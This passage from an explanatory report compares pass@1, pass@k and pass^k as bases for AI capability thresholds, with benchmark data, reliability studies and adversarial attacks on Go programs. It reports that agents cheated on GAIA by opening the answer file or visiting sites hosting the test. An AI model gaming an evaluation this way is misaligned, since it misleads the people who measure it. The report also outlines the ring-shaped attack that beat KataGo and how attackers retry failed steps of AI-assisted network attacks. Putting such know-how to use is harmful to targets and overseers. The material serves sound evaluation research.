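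Epoch AI tested five models, and only a pre-release version of Astra solved anything. It disproved problem 74 for $218 and proved problem 126 for $247. The official score is therefore 2 out of 68, or 3%.

A pricing mistake showed how much the score depends on the budget. OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the testers metered its spending at Sol's. Astra cost about twice as much, and its failed attempts had actually used $545 to $572 each. One attempt in the same run disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, for $405, but it did not count because it cost more than $300. With a limit of $500, the score would have been three. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that the model paced itself by a meter that showed about $160 when it had spent $300, so it might have behaved differently with the correct figure.

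Epoch AI then made further attempts with the same model, with larger budgets and changes to the agent's setup. Counting every attempt, the results were:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

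Astra thus solved five problems at least once, for more than $220,000 in total. The official run cost roughly $20,000, about the price of 68 attempts at $300 each. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) keeps the official score at 3% because the extra attempts had different budgets and setups, and some problems got more tries than others.

The 3% success rate is an estimate of a mathematician's chance of getting a solution by posing one problem of this kind and paying up to $300. Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by this rate to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution, including failed attempts. The two successes were probably not luck, because Astra solved both problems every time, always for less than $300.

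The five solved problems are evidence of what Astra can reach when someone spends more. Five is not a pass@k score, because the number of attempts varied. Each successful attempt on the three additional problems cost more than $300, so only two published solves were at the official budget. The larger budgets made the difference, although luck mattered too, since Astra solved two of the three additional problems in only one of three attempts each.

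The repeated attempts also allow a rough pass@1 estimate for the looser conditions. Averaging the success rates of the five problems with zeros for the other 63 gives 4.7%, or 3.2 expected solutions. Pooling the attempts in the table instead gives 14 successes in 192, about 7%, but that is too high because Epoch AI ran the easiest problem six times, and a fair average weights every problem equally.

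None of these figures is a ceiling on what AI could do at the time. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. OpenAI's October release accounted for many of them, and OpenAI described the model behind it as significantly more capable than Astra. The official score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because the $300 has to cover translating a proof into Lean as well as finding it. When an OpenAI model solved another Erdős problem earlier in the year, the written proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines.

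### The average and the pass mark

Even with a fixed budget, a system that always solves half the tasks gets the same average as one that solves every task half the time. In BC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 59.8% and fixed 38.6% of the bugs in all five runs, while GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 60.8% and fixed 49.5% in all five. Both ran in GitHub Copilot but on slightly different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is rough. Sun and Hansen report both scores, and even supporters of the average may want to do the same.

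A rule based on pass@1 also needs a pass mark, and 50% is a common choice. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, uses 50% for its main time horizon. This mark is convenient because above it, success is more likely than failure. However, chance also affects the measured success rate most when the true rate is 50%. With ten attempts at one task, the standard error is 16 percentage points at a true success rate of 50% and 7 at 95%.

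A 50% mark has no particular connection to expert ability, though. Claude Opus 4.6 would pass it on BC-Bench, where developers had already fixed every bug, and Astra would fail it by a wide margin on problems that no mathematician had solved. If the mark were based on what people had achieved on the same tasks, Astra would pass and Claude Opus 4.6 might fail. But the choice of tasks biases both comparisons, because Bloom selected problems that people had failed to solve, while Sun and Hansen selected bugs that people had fixed.

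## The case for judging by dependable performance

If an AI system has a pass@1 of 60% on legal contracts, a client can't tell from the score which contracts are sound, so he has to check them all. People mostly hire experts to avoid this checking. Supporters of dependable performance therefore think an AI system reaches expert level on a task only when it succeeds almost every time. They would score it by pass^k with a large k, or by a stricter measure that also covers unusual and hostile conditions.

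### What it means to be able to do something

One argument for this view starts from the ordinary meaning of "can". In the 1970s the philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life. The player can't repeat the feat, and Kenny concluded that he doesn't have the ability to hit the bull. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. A capability threshold at expert level covers systems that have an expert's ability.
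2. Whoever has an ability succeeds reliably when he tries, at least in suitable conditions.
3. A system that succeeds only now and then does not succeed reliably.
4. Such a system therefore lacks an expert's ability, however good its best attempt is.

J. L. Austin's 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans" gives an example that challenges a strict reading of the second premise. A golfer misses a very short putt and is angry with himself because he could have holed it. He tried, and he means that he could have holed it in those same conditions. Austin thought that the golfer could still be right. So neither one failure nor one success settles whether someone has an ability. How often someone can fail and still have the ability depends on the task. A golfer who missed half his very short putts could hardly claim to be good at them, but a baseball batter who gets a hit in three of ten at-bats is among the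 best in the major leagues.

Philosophers have also applied the idea to machine learning models. On one such account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Tries" doesn't imply intentions here. A model tries to add two numbers if addition is the best explanation of its output, and a tester can check this by changing the question. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". If a user has told the model to answer 57 to everything, its answer won't change with the numbers, so the correct answer was a coincidence.

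The condition about trying also distinguishes inability from refusal. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that refuses nine times in ten but succeeds whenever it complies still has the capability. Counting refusals as failures would make pass^k far too low for a rule about what a system can do.

Some machine learning papers define capability in a similar way. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar test items. According to the paper, a single failure doesn't show that a capability is missing, because an ambiguous question or an error in reading the answer may have caused it. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the chance that a model solves them within a computing budget. A task is practically impossible for the model if the chance is below a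 tiny bound, ε, and the model has a stable capability, rather than a run of lucky guesses, if the chance reaches a second bound, δ. But δ can be any number above 0 and up to 1, so the definition doesn't settle whether a success rate of 30% is enough.

### A system that succeeds five times in a hundred

Suppose a system solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of its attempts, and most experts never solve it. The numbered argument implies that the system lacks the ability. But Kenny's player lacks the ability because he can't repeat his success. This system can, so luck is a poor explanation for its successes. In 100 attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least three times, while a darts player who hits the bull once in 10,000 throws has about a one-in-six-million chance of hitting it at least three times.

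A repeatable success rate is not enough to show ability, though. In another of Kenny's examples, someone tries to pick a red card from a pack without seeing the faces. He will succeed about half the time however long you test him, but he has no ability to pick out red cards, because anybody would do as well. The two cases differ when compared with novices, since the card picker does no better than they would, while the 5% system does better than most experts.

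It would be odd to rank this system below experts who never solve the problem, and pass^k does not do so. The system succeeds twice in a row 0.25% of the time and the experts never do, so the system stays ahead for every k, though its lead shrinks toward zero as k grows. A rule could deny that the system has reached expert level only by setting a fixed pass mark, such as success in nine attempts out of ten, and the experts would fail that too.

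A 5% average could also come from a system that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the others. Astra's results on the Erdős problems were partly like this. Its official score was low, but it succeeded every time on two problems that no mathematician had solved, so it was dependable on those two.

On the philosophical account, even the 5% system may have the ability, because the method of drawing a model's outputs is one of the background conditions. Software that ran the system 90 times and returned a success would succeed 99% of the time, provided that a checker could recognise successes. Elaborate software might turn the model into a new one, but then the new model would have the ability. The required reliability can also vary with the capability. For some harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, a single case may be enough to cause concern. The meaning of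 "can" therefore rules out the lucky darts player, but it doesn't set a success rate for other cases.

### How engineers measure reliability

The engineering argument relies less on definitions. In fields where failures kill people, a good average is not enough. American aviation regulators, for example, aim for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues applied this approach to AI agents in a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They cite Air Canada, which a Canadian tribunal held responsible after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about refunds for a flight to a family funeral. A human agent could have made the same mistake, but the chatbot gave no sign of doubt and did not pass the question on to someone who knew.

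The study divides reliability into four dimensions, measured with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the study measured it | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree | Five runs of each task | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether results survive changed conditions | Tool faults, altered data formats, five rewordings of each instruction | Most models cope with faults, but many still stumble over rewordings |
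| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its results | The agent's rating of its own confidence after each task | Confidence is closer to average accuracy, but often still doesn't separate successes from failures |
| Safety | How often and how badly an agent breaks rules | A language model that judged each run | Fewer violations, mostly wrong charges or refunds |

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo (early 2024) to mid-2026 models such as GPT-5.5. They used the 165 validation tasks of GAIA, a test for general assistants that have to browse the web and handle files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They set the temperature to 0 where possible.

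Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability, an average of the first three dimensions, improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes updates, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% would still get a good mean score.

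Outcome consistency is the measure closest to pass^k. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded.

If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, its success rate p is 0.8 and the task's score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. One success in five also gives 0.36, two or three give 0.04, and five identical results give 1. A single run that differs from the other four therefore lowers a task's score by almost two-thirds.

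An earlier version of the formula overestimated the spread of pass/fail results, so any task whose runs didn't all pass or all fail scored 0. It was corrected after readers noticed the mistake. With the corrected formula, scores are slightly too high when a task has only five runs. An agent that tossed a fair coin on every task would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five tosses can't split evenly.

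On the tracker, the most accurate agent (80.0%) has an outcome consistency of 0.85. The least accurate agent (16.7%) has 0.80, because it fails so regularly. The least consistent agent, at 0.55, solves about half the tasks.

Consistency is more informative when reported with accuracy. Suppose an agent always solves 70% of the tasks, never solves 10%, and has even odds on the remaining 20%. Its expected accuracy would be 80%, and its expected consistency would be 0.84, almost the same as the most accurate agent's. But it would solve only about 71% of the tasks five times out of five.

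Small models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs differ more. This fits their finding that agents tended to use the same kinds of action in every run but in a different order. If the explanation is right, systems could become less consistent for a while as they become more capable.

### How far the study can be trusted

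Rabanser and colleagues list several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and they relied on a language model to judge safety. Other researchers might reasonably choose other metrics. Running agents at a temperature of 0 may also make them look more consistent than they would be at settings that maximise accuracy.

The team also found that agents could cheat on GAIA by opening a file that contained the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites that host the test. Looking up answers makes an agent appear both more accurate and more consistent. Princeton reports that the team has closed these routes. The study did not include newer systems such as Astra, so the trend it found may not have continued.

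Five runs are also too few to identify a highly dependable system. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task succeeds in all five runs 59% of the time, and then looks the same as an agent that never fails.

The appendix answers two objections, one of which is that reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this only for models with perfect accuracy. Below that, two equally accurate models can differ in how predictably they fail. Users can avoid giving a model the tasks it always fails, but they can't plan around a model that fails different tasks each time. This answer is convincing for the models in the study. On tests where a system has reached the maximum score, as Astra did on Irregular's network-attack challenges, the objection holds and the choice between peak and reliable scores makes no difference.

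The other objection is that reliability isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be consistent but nearly useless. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or drop a dimension that doesn't suit their purpose. That works for a company choosing software, but a legal threshold needs fixed weights. And in the search for a new drug or an unknown software flaw, repeated attempts are worth running because they vary.

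Reliability serves opposite purposes in safety engineering and in capability thresholds. Rabanser and colleagues recommend minimum scores that an agent must reach before a company lets it work unattended, just as an aircraft must pass certification before it carries passengers. A stricter standard there keeps more systems out of use, but under a rule that restricts systems once they reach expert level, it lets more systems through. The engineering argument is therefore strong for deciding whether to trust an AI system with a job, but it gives much less support to a pass^k test for whether a system is too capable to release.

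### What each further nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that each nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He said the team got through two or three in his roughly five years on Tesla's self-driving software. If other AI systems develop the same way, a system may match experts in a demonstration years before anyone can rely on it.

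The effort of testing grows faster than the effort Karpathy describes. The last column shows how many successes in a row a tester needs to rule out a lower success rate with 95% confidence.

| Success rate | Chance of 100 successes in a row | Successes in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 99% | 37% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 2,995 |

Confirming each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many attempts. At $300 an attempt, the limit in Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark, testing for three nines (99.9%) on a single task would cost about $900,000. A rule that restricted only systems with proven dependability would therefore depend on an expensive test that the developer would have little reason to pay for.

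Karpathy's claim is based on his experience as an engineer working on cars, not on measurement. The small gains in the Princeton study are consistent with it. But in OpenAI's tests, attacks that hide instructions succeeded about 18 times less often against Astra than against an earlier model, a gain of more than one nine. Some kinds of dependability may therefore improve quickly when a developer works on them.

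### Go programs that beat professionals and lost to a trick

A system with a perfect pass^k can still fail badly when an opponent chooses the conditions, and supporters of a worst-case standard think an expert-level system must perform well under those conditions too. Their best evidence comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. The AI program ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and a later program, KataGo, beat ELF OpenGo.

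Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but had no access to its internals. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations in a search measured in "visits". With 4,096 visits, which the team considers enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

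The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the group. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, used it to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine free stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

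KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a repaired version. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired version at 4,096 visits, using a slight variation on the same trick.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested more thorough repairs, with a new attacker each time:

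| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| More training on ring positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | Lost 56% of games at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the program learned to counter them | Lost 81% of games at 512 visits to one attacker, and 42% at 65,536 visits to another |
| A different kind of neural network, a vision transformer | Still lost to ring attacks |

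More search reduces the weakness but does not remove it. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, one attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when the network's search increased from 4,096 visits to 65,536. Another attacker exploited a new flaw, getting the same network to give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing. This attacker won 91% of its games at 512 visits but did worse against deeper search.

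Most of the successful attacks still use the ring. KataGo's developer noted this about the attacks on the nine-round program and the vision transformer in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of its work. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that trains only against copies of itself may never learn to judge these shapes. People easily learn to judge them, and a player who knows the trick can explain to a novice how to avoid it.

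### Whether the programs were superhuman

The programs were dependably superhuman against people who play normal Go. Before the attacks, KataGo would have scored nearly perfectly on a pass^k test against professionals. But the players can't be ranked on a single scale, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker. Anyone who claims that a program is better than all humans has to specify how the humans play.

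One definition of robustness that Tseng and colleagues use is that nobody can lead a program into a losing blunder that a human would avoid. KataGo fails that test. A professional who lost to such a trick would soon stop falling for it, but KataGo's network stays the same until somebody retrains it, and retraining hasn't fully solved the problem. That is a reason to count the failure against KataGo, even though this may seem unfair because nobody has spent thousands of days of computing on the weaknesses of one human player.

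Worst-case performance is hard to use as a legal standard because someone has to search for the conditions under which a system does worst. Pass@1 averages a system's success rate over the conditions in the test, while the worst case is its lowest success rate under any permitted conditions. A successful attack sets an upper limit on that lowest rate, but a search that finds nothing doesn't show that no weakness exists. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no earlier use of the flaws they found. A regulator who examined the program in 2021 would probably have found it robust.

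The standard would also create a bad incentive if a restriction depended on it, because a developer could keep a system rated below expert level by leaving one known weakness in place. A Go program that loses to the ring trick would then be exempt from a rule against superhuman Go programs, although it would still beat almost every professional who didn't know the trick.

### Systems that can do harm before they are dependable

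The main objection to this view is that a rule that waits for dependability would miss systems that can already do great harm. At the success rates AISI measured on its simulated company network, the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview would take over the network in five out of five attempts only 0.2% and 8% of the time. Neither would come close to passing a test of dependable performance, but an attacker with five tries would probably succeed at least once with either. If Karpathy is right about the work needed for each additional nine of reliability, a system could stay this dangerous but undependable for years.

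Worst-case performance can also badly understate the danger of an AI system when the user chooses the conditions. Someone who misuses a system picks the task, the prompt and the moment, and can avoid the conditions in which it fails. Weaknesses that only an opponent would exploit matter to that user only if the target knows about them. Worst-case performance is the right measure when other people choose the conditions, as with a customer-service agent, whose inputs come from strangers, some of whom want to cheat.

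Supporters of dependability can answer that some serious harms require it. OpenAI's study of severe cyber incidents suggested this. One failed step can ruin everything that depends on it, as in Kremer's O-ring model. If an AI system had to run such an operation alone, a low pass^k, the chance that it succeeds on all k attempts at a task, would be reassuring.

A low pass^k would be less reassuring if a person worked with the system. Rabanser and colleagues attribute the success of AI coding assistants, despite their errors, to the programmers who review the output before using it. An attacker can likewise check each step and repeat any that fail, as long as the failure doesn't give him away. In those cases, a low pass^k limits only what the system can do without him.

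## How far the scores differ on the same tasks

The choice between pass@1, pass@k and pass^k matters only if the scores lead to different verdicts on the same tasks, and sometimes the scores are identical. In an invented example, System A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while System B solves each task in 40% of its attempts.

| System | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
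| A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 92% | 1% |

B scores higher than A only on pass@5. A succeeds and fails on the same tasks every time, so extra attempts don't change its score. B almost always solves a task within five attempts but hardly ever solves it five times in a row. With a pass mark of 60%, a regulator who used pass@5 would restrict B, while one who used either of the other scores would restrict neither system.

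### Why an average is not enough

The gap between pass@k and pass^k depends on how a system's success rate varies from task to task, so the single-task formulas don't work on an average over many tasks. A's average is 50%, which the formulas would turn into a pass^5 of 3% (0.5 to the fifth power) and a pass@5 of 97%, but both scores are actually 50%. Whenever some tasks are harder for a system than others, applying the formulas to the average makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high.

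For two attempts, the size of the error has a simple formula:

pass^2 = (pass@1)² + the variance of the success rates over the tasks.

B's success rates have no variance, so its pass^2 is 0.4², or 16%. A's variance is 0.25, the largest possible for an average of 50%, so its pass^2 is 0.5² + 0.25, or 50%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the difference between pass^k and the average success rate raised to the power k as a sign of hidden differences between tasks. Dividing the variance by its largest possible value, pass@1 × (1 − pass@1), gives a number from 0 for a system like B to 1 for a system like A. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats this number as the correlation between two attempts at a task.

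The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the chance that a series of k attempts contains both successes and failures, because such a series counts towards pass@k but not pass^k. For five attempts, the gap is zero for A and 91% for B. Pass@1 always lies between the other two scores, so switching from one score to another can't change a system's result by more than this gap.

### Estimating the scores from a limited number of attempts

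The method of counting selections, which Chen and colleagues used for pass@k, works for both scores. If a system succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The tester then averages the results over the tasks. For seven successes in ten attempts and k = 3, the estimates are 119/120, or 99%, for pass@3 and 35/120, or 29%, for pass^3.

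Putting the observed rate of 0.7 into the single-task formulas instead gives 97% for pass@k and 34% for pass^k. On average, this underestimates pass@k and overestimates pass^k, whereas counting selections is correct on average if the attempts are independent.

Counting selections requires at least k attempts, so ten attempts can't give an estimate of pass^20. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, the estimated standard error is zero when all attempts fail or all succeed, so the result looks more certain than it is.

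### Gaps in software repair and planning

Bjarnason and colleagues applied these estimates to their ten attempts at each of 500 software tasks. In *ORAgentBench*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) did the same with three attempts by one system, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at each of 107 planning problems, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff. The agent must write and run a program that produces a plan, and a hidden program checks whether the plan obeys the rules and is good enough. The table compares the measured scores with the scores expected from the same pass@1 if all tasks were equally hard.

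| System | k | pass@1 | pass@k, measured | pass@k, equal difficulty | pass^k, measured | pass^k, equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview (software) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 (software) | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (planning) | 3 | 27.1% | 43.9% | 61.3% | 13.1% | 2.0% |

All three systems fall between A and B. The gap between the best and dependable scores is 37 points for DeepSWE-preview, 27 for Devstral-2 and 31 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These gaps are large enough to change many verdicts, but much smaller than the averages alone suggest.

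Bjarnason and colleagues also report a largest gap of 24.9 points. They describe it in their introduction as the distance between best-case and worst-case performance, but in their results it is only the gain from pass@1 to pass@5. Devstral-2 gained 24.9 points with one of the two scaffolds and 12.7 points with the other, at a slightly different temperature. A regulator therefore can't assume that a gap measured with one scaffold will hold for the same model in another product.

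In three attempts at each of the 107 planning tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never solved 60, solved 21 once and 12 twice, and solved 14 every time. It scores about 0.48 on the scale from B to A, roughly halfway. The scores differ most, in relative terms, on the hardest tasks. The model solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only one in all three attempts, while it solved 18 of the 32 easy tasks at least once and seven in all three. This matters for a threshold meant to catch rare abilities, because the hard tasks test for them.

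Comparing systems by different scores also gives misleading rankings. GPT-5.4, the strongest system in the main comparison, solved 35.5% of the tasks in a single run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best of three beats that, but GPT-5.4 would presumably also gain from two more attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had only three runs, and Li, Cai and colleagues picked one of them because it resembled the system's main result, so the true variation may be a little larger.

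### Office work, twenty times over

The largest gaps come from Thinkingbox, a test of office work by researchers at Microsoft and four universities. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had 18 models attempt each of 507 tasks 20 times. The tasks come from retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. To refund part of an order, for example, an agent has to find the right item, check whether the rules allow a refund, ask a simulated customer for any missing confirmation, and leave all other records alone. Software checks the final state of the database, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every check.

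| Model | pass@1 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Sol scores almost 4 points higher than Astra on a single attempt but 25 points lower on dependability. A rule restricting models with a pass@1 above 60% would cover Sol but not Astra, and changing the criterion to a pass^20 above 40% would reverse this. Kimi K3 scores below both on a single attempt but has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models, 93.9%.

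Claude Opus 5 resembles system A more than system B. If it solved every task 66.5% of the time, its pass^20 would be 0.03% rather than 47.5%. It must therefore be very reliable on nearly half the tasks.

The pass^20 figures are somewhat too high because Li, Ko and colleagues put observed rates straight into the formula. A task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 counts as 0.95^20, or 36%, even though the model failed once. Sol solved 82 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts, so a direct count gives a pass^20 of 16.2% instead of 22.0%. The correction may differ for Astra, but it probably wouldn't remove a lead of 25 points. The simulated customer's replies can also vary between attempts, so the model may not be responsible for every difference.

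In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that one agent's score in their customer-service test fell from about 61% for one attempt to 25% for eight. The Thinkingbox results show that such large drops still occur in some 2026 models but are much smaller in others.

A high pass@20 also matters to regulators planning for future models. If a model sometimes solves a task, its developer can train it to do so more often, so its pass@20 may become a later version's pass@1. However, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework* warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model can do after training.

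*Bank-World* (2026) tested two real systems much like A and B. In one setting, a Gemini model from Google and an Opus model from Anthropic each attempted 25 banking tasks eight times. Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. Opus solved 17 at least once and six all eight times. Gemini therefore scores higher on pass@8 (76% to 68%), while Opus scores higher on pass^8 (24% to 0%). Gemini's lead on pass@8 is only two tasks and could easily be due to chance.

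The two models' scores separate as the number of attempts grows. Opus falls from 33% at pass^2 to 27% at pass^4 and then levels off at 24%, because the six tasks it solved on every attempt count however long the series is. Gemini solved no task on every attempt, so its score falls from 24% to 13% and then to zero.

### Unanimous results in METR's data

In METR's time-horizon tests, repeated attempts by one AI system at one task usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 systems on 228 software tasks and found that this happened for 83% of the system-task pairs. They would have expected about 60% if attempts were independent and the success rate depended only on the system and on how long the task takes a person.

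The gap between pass@k and pass^k equals the share of mixed sets, so it averaged 17 points in METR's data rather than the expected 40. This average counts every set equally, with as many attempts as METR happened to make. A system with a 17-point gap would get the same result on all three scores unless its pass@1 was within 17 points of the pass mark. The choice of score therefore matters less on these tasks than it would if attempts were like coin flips.

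But the figure probably understates the gap in the cases a regulator would care about. The 26 systems range from models like GPT-4, with a time horizon of about 4 minutes, to Claude Mythos. Many sets of attempts are unanimous only because the task is far too hard or too easy for the system. Mixed results are more common on tasks near the limit of a system's ability, and capability thresholds concern that limit.

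Sets with fewer attempts are also more likely to be unanimous. Zhao counts about 24,000 attempts in the METR release with 228 tasks, or about four per set if every system tried every task. In Thinkingbox, with 20 attempts per task, only 29% of Sol's sets were unanimous.

### Unequal difficulty or correlated attempts

Two explanations could account for the extra unanimity in METR's data, and they have different consequences for testing.

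Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose two tasks each take a person an hour, and a system always solves one and never the other. A curve based on human time gives both tasks a success rate of 50% and predicts mixed results on repeated attempts, but the attempts at each task all end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found evidence that human time misses some of what makes a task hard for AI. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole range of task lengths, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A 50% time horizon of one hour may therefore describe a system that dependably solves half the one-hour tasks, like A, rather than one with even odds on each, like B.

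The other explanation is that attempts at the same task aren't independent, for instance because one server fault spoils several of them. Nguyen and Fithian allow for this dependence in their preferred statistical model, which gives less weight to sets with many attempts. But their correction covers anything about a particular system and task that the model misses, including unequal difficulty, so it can't separate the two explanations.

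Zhao tried to separate the effects of shared conditions and unequal difficulty by comparing attempts that METR started close together with attempts from different batches. If shared conditions mattered, two attempts from the same batch should both succeed more often than two from different batches. On METR's two data releases, the estimated extra correlation was −0.04 and 0.01, both compatible with zero. This is only weak support for unequal difficulty, because in simulations with a modest true extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected the effect only 5% to 13% of the time.

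If tasks differ only in difficulty, a regulator can make all the attempts in one day and trust the estimates. If attempts share temporary conditions, testing on a single day will make pass^k look too high and pass@k too low, and a user who tries again next week may succeed on a task the tester always failed. Spreading the attempts over several days would take little extra effort and protect against this.

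### Systems that are consistently wrong

An agent that always fails has no gap between pass@3 and pass^3, just like an agent that always succeeds. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, with three attempts at each task. On one group of 18 tasks, one agent scored zero on both measures. Only two of the 13 agents tested solved any task in this group on all three attempts.

As with the consistency scores of Rabanser and colleagues, adding the success rate is enough to tell such an agent from a good one. But pass@1 doesn't distinguish two kinds of failure. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient received a certain treatment in time, and the record doesn't contain the answer. One system says yes in every attempt. Another says yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time. Both are always wrong, so both score zero on pass@1, pass@k and pass^k. If the doctor asks twice, the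 second system's answers will differ about half the time, which gives him a reason to check. The first will repeat its mistake, and he may trust it more because its answers match. Taking a majority vote over many attempts would not help him with either system.

Real systems seem to make errors of this kind. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about real, anonymised hospital patients. The possible verdicts were yes, no, "lack of data" and "medically ambiguous". The best system got 76.1% right. All 16 gave definite answers to unanswerable questions more often than they declined to answer questions that had a definite answer. Since every system erred in the same direction, bad luck is an unlikely cause, and asking again would probably often produce the same mistake.

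A correct verdict can also rest on a faulty method. Chatrath and colleagues prohibited certain shortcuts in the investigation and counted a verdict as correct only if the system used none of them. Accuracy then fell by 4.8 to 14.8 percentage points, depending on the system, and the systems' ranking changed. A system that takes the same shortcut every time could have a high pass^k and still fail when the shortcut stops working.

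Chatrath and colleagues therefore score reliability separately from accuracy. A useful measure of consistent error would be the share of tasks on which a system gives the same wrong answer in every attempt. Calculating it requires the answers themselves, not just a record of passes and failures. It suits verdicts and diagnoses better than programs, which can fail in many ways. A rule against dangerous abilities doesn't need this measure, because an attack that fails the same way every time doesn't help an attacker. A hospital does need it before letting staff treat agreement between attempts as a reason to trust the answer.

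## Whether the successful attempt can be recognised

Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, even if a user couldn't tell which one. A tester can identify it with an answer key, but someone with a new problem usually has no key and must pick an attempt using a *checker*, which is whatever is used to tell a successful attempt from a failed one, such as a test suite, a formal proof system, a model or a person. How close that person's success rate comes to pass@k depends on how often the checker accepts failed attempts and how often it rejects successful ones.

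### What an accepted answer is worth

Suppose a system succeeds on 5% of attempts, and a checker accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the system produces about 50 right answers and 950 wrong ones. The checker accepts 47.5 of each on average, so an accepted answer is right only half the time. The system needs 20 attempts on average to produce a right answer, and about 21 to produce a right answer that the checker accepts.

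If p is the success rate, a the share of right answers that the checker accepts and b the share of wrong ones, then

share of accepted answers that are right = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The table shows this share for checkers that accept 95% of right answers.

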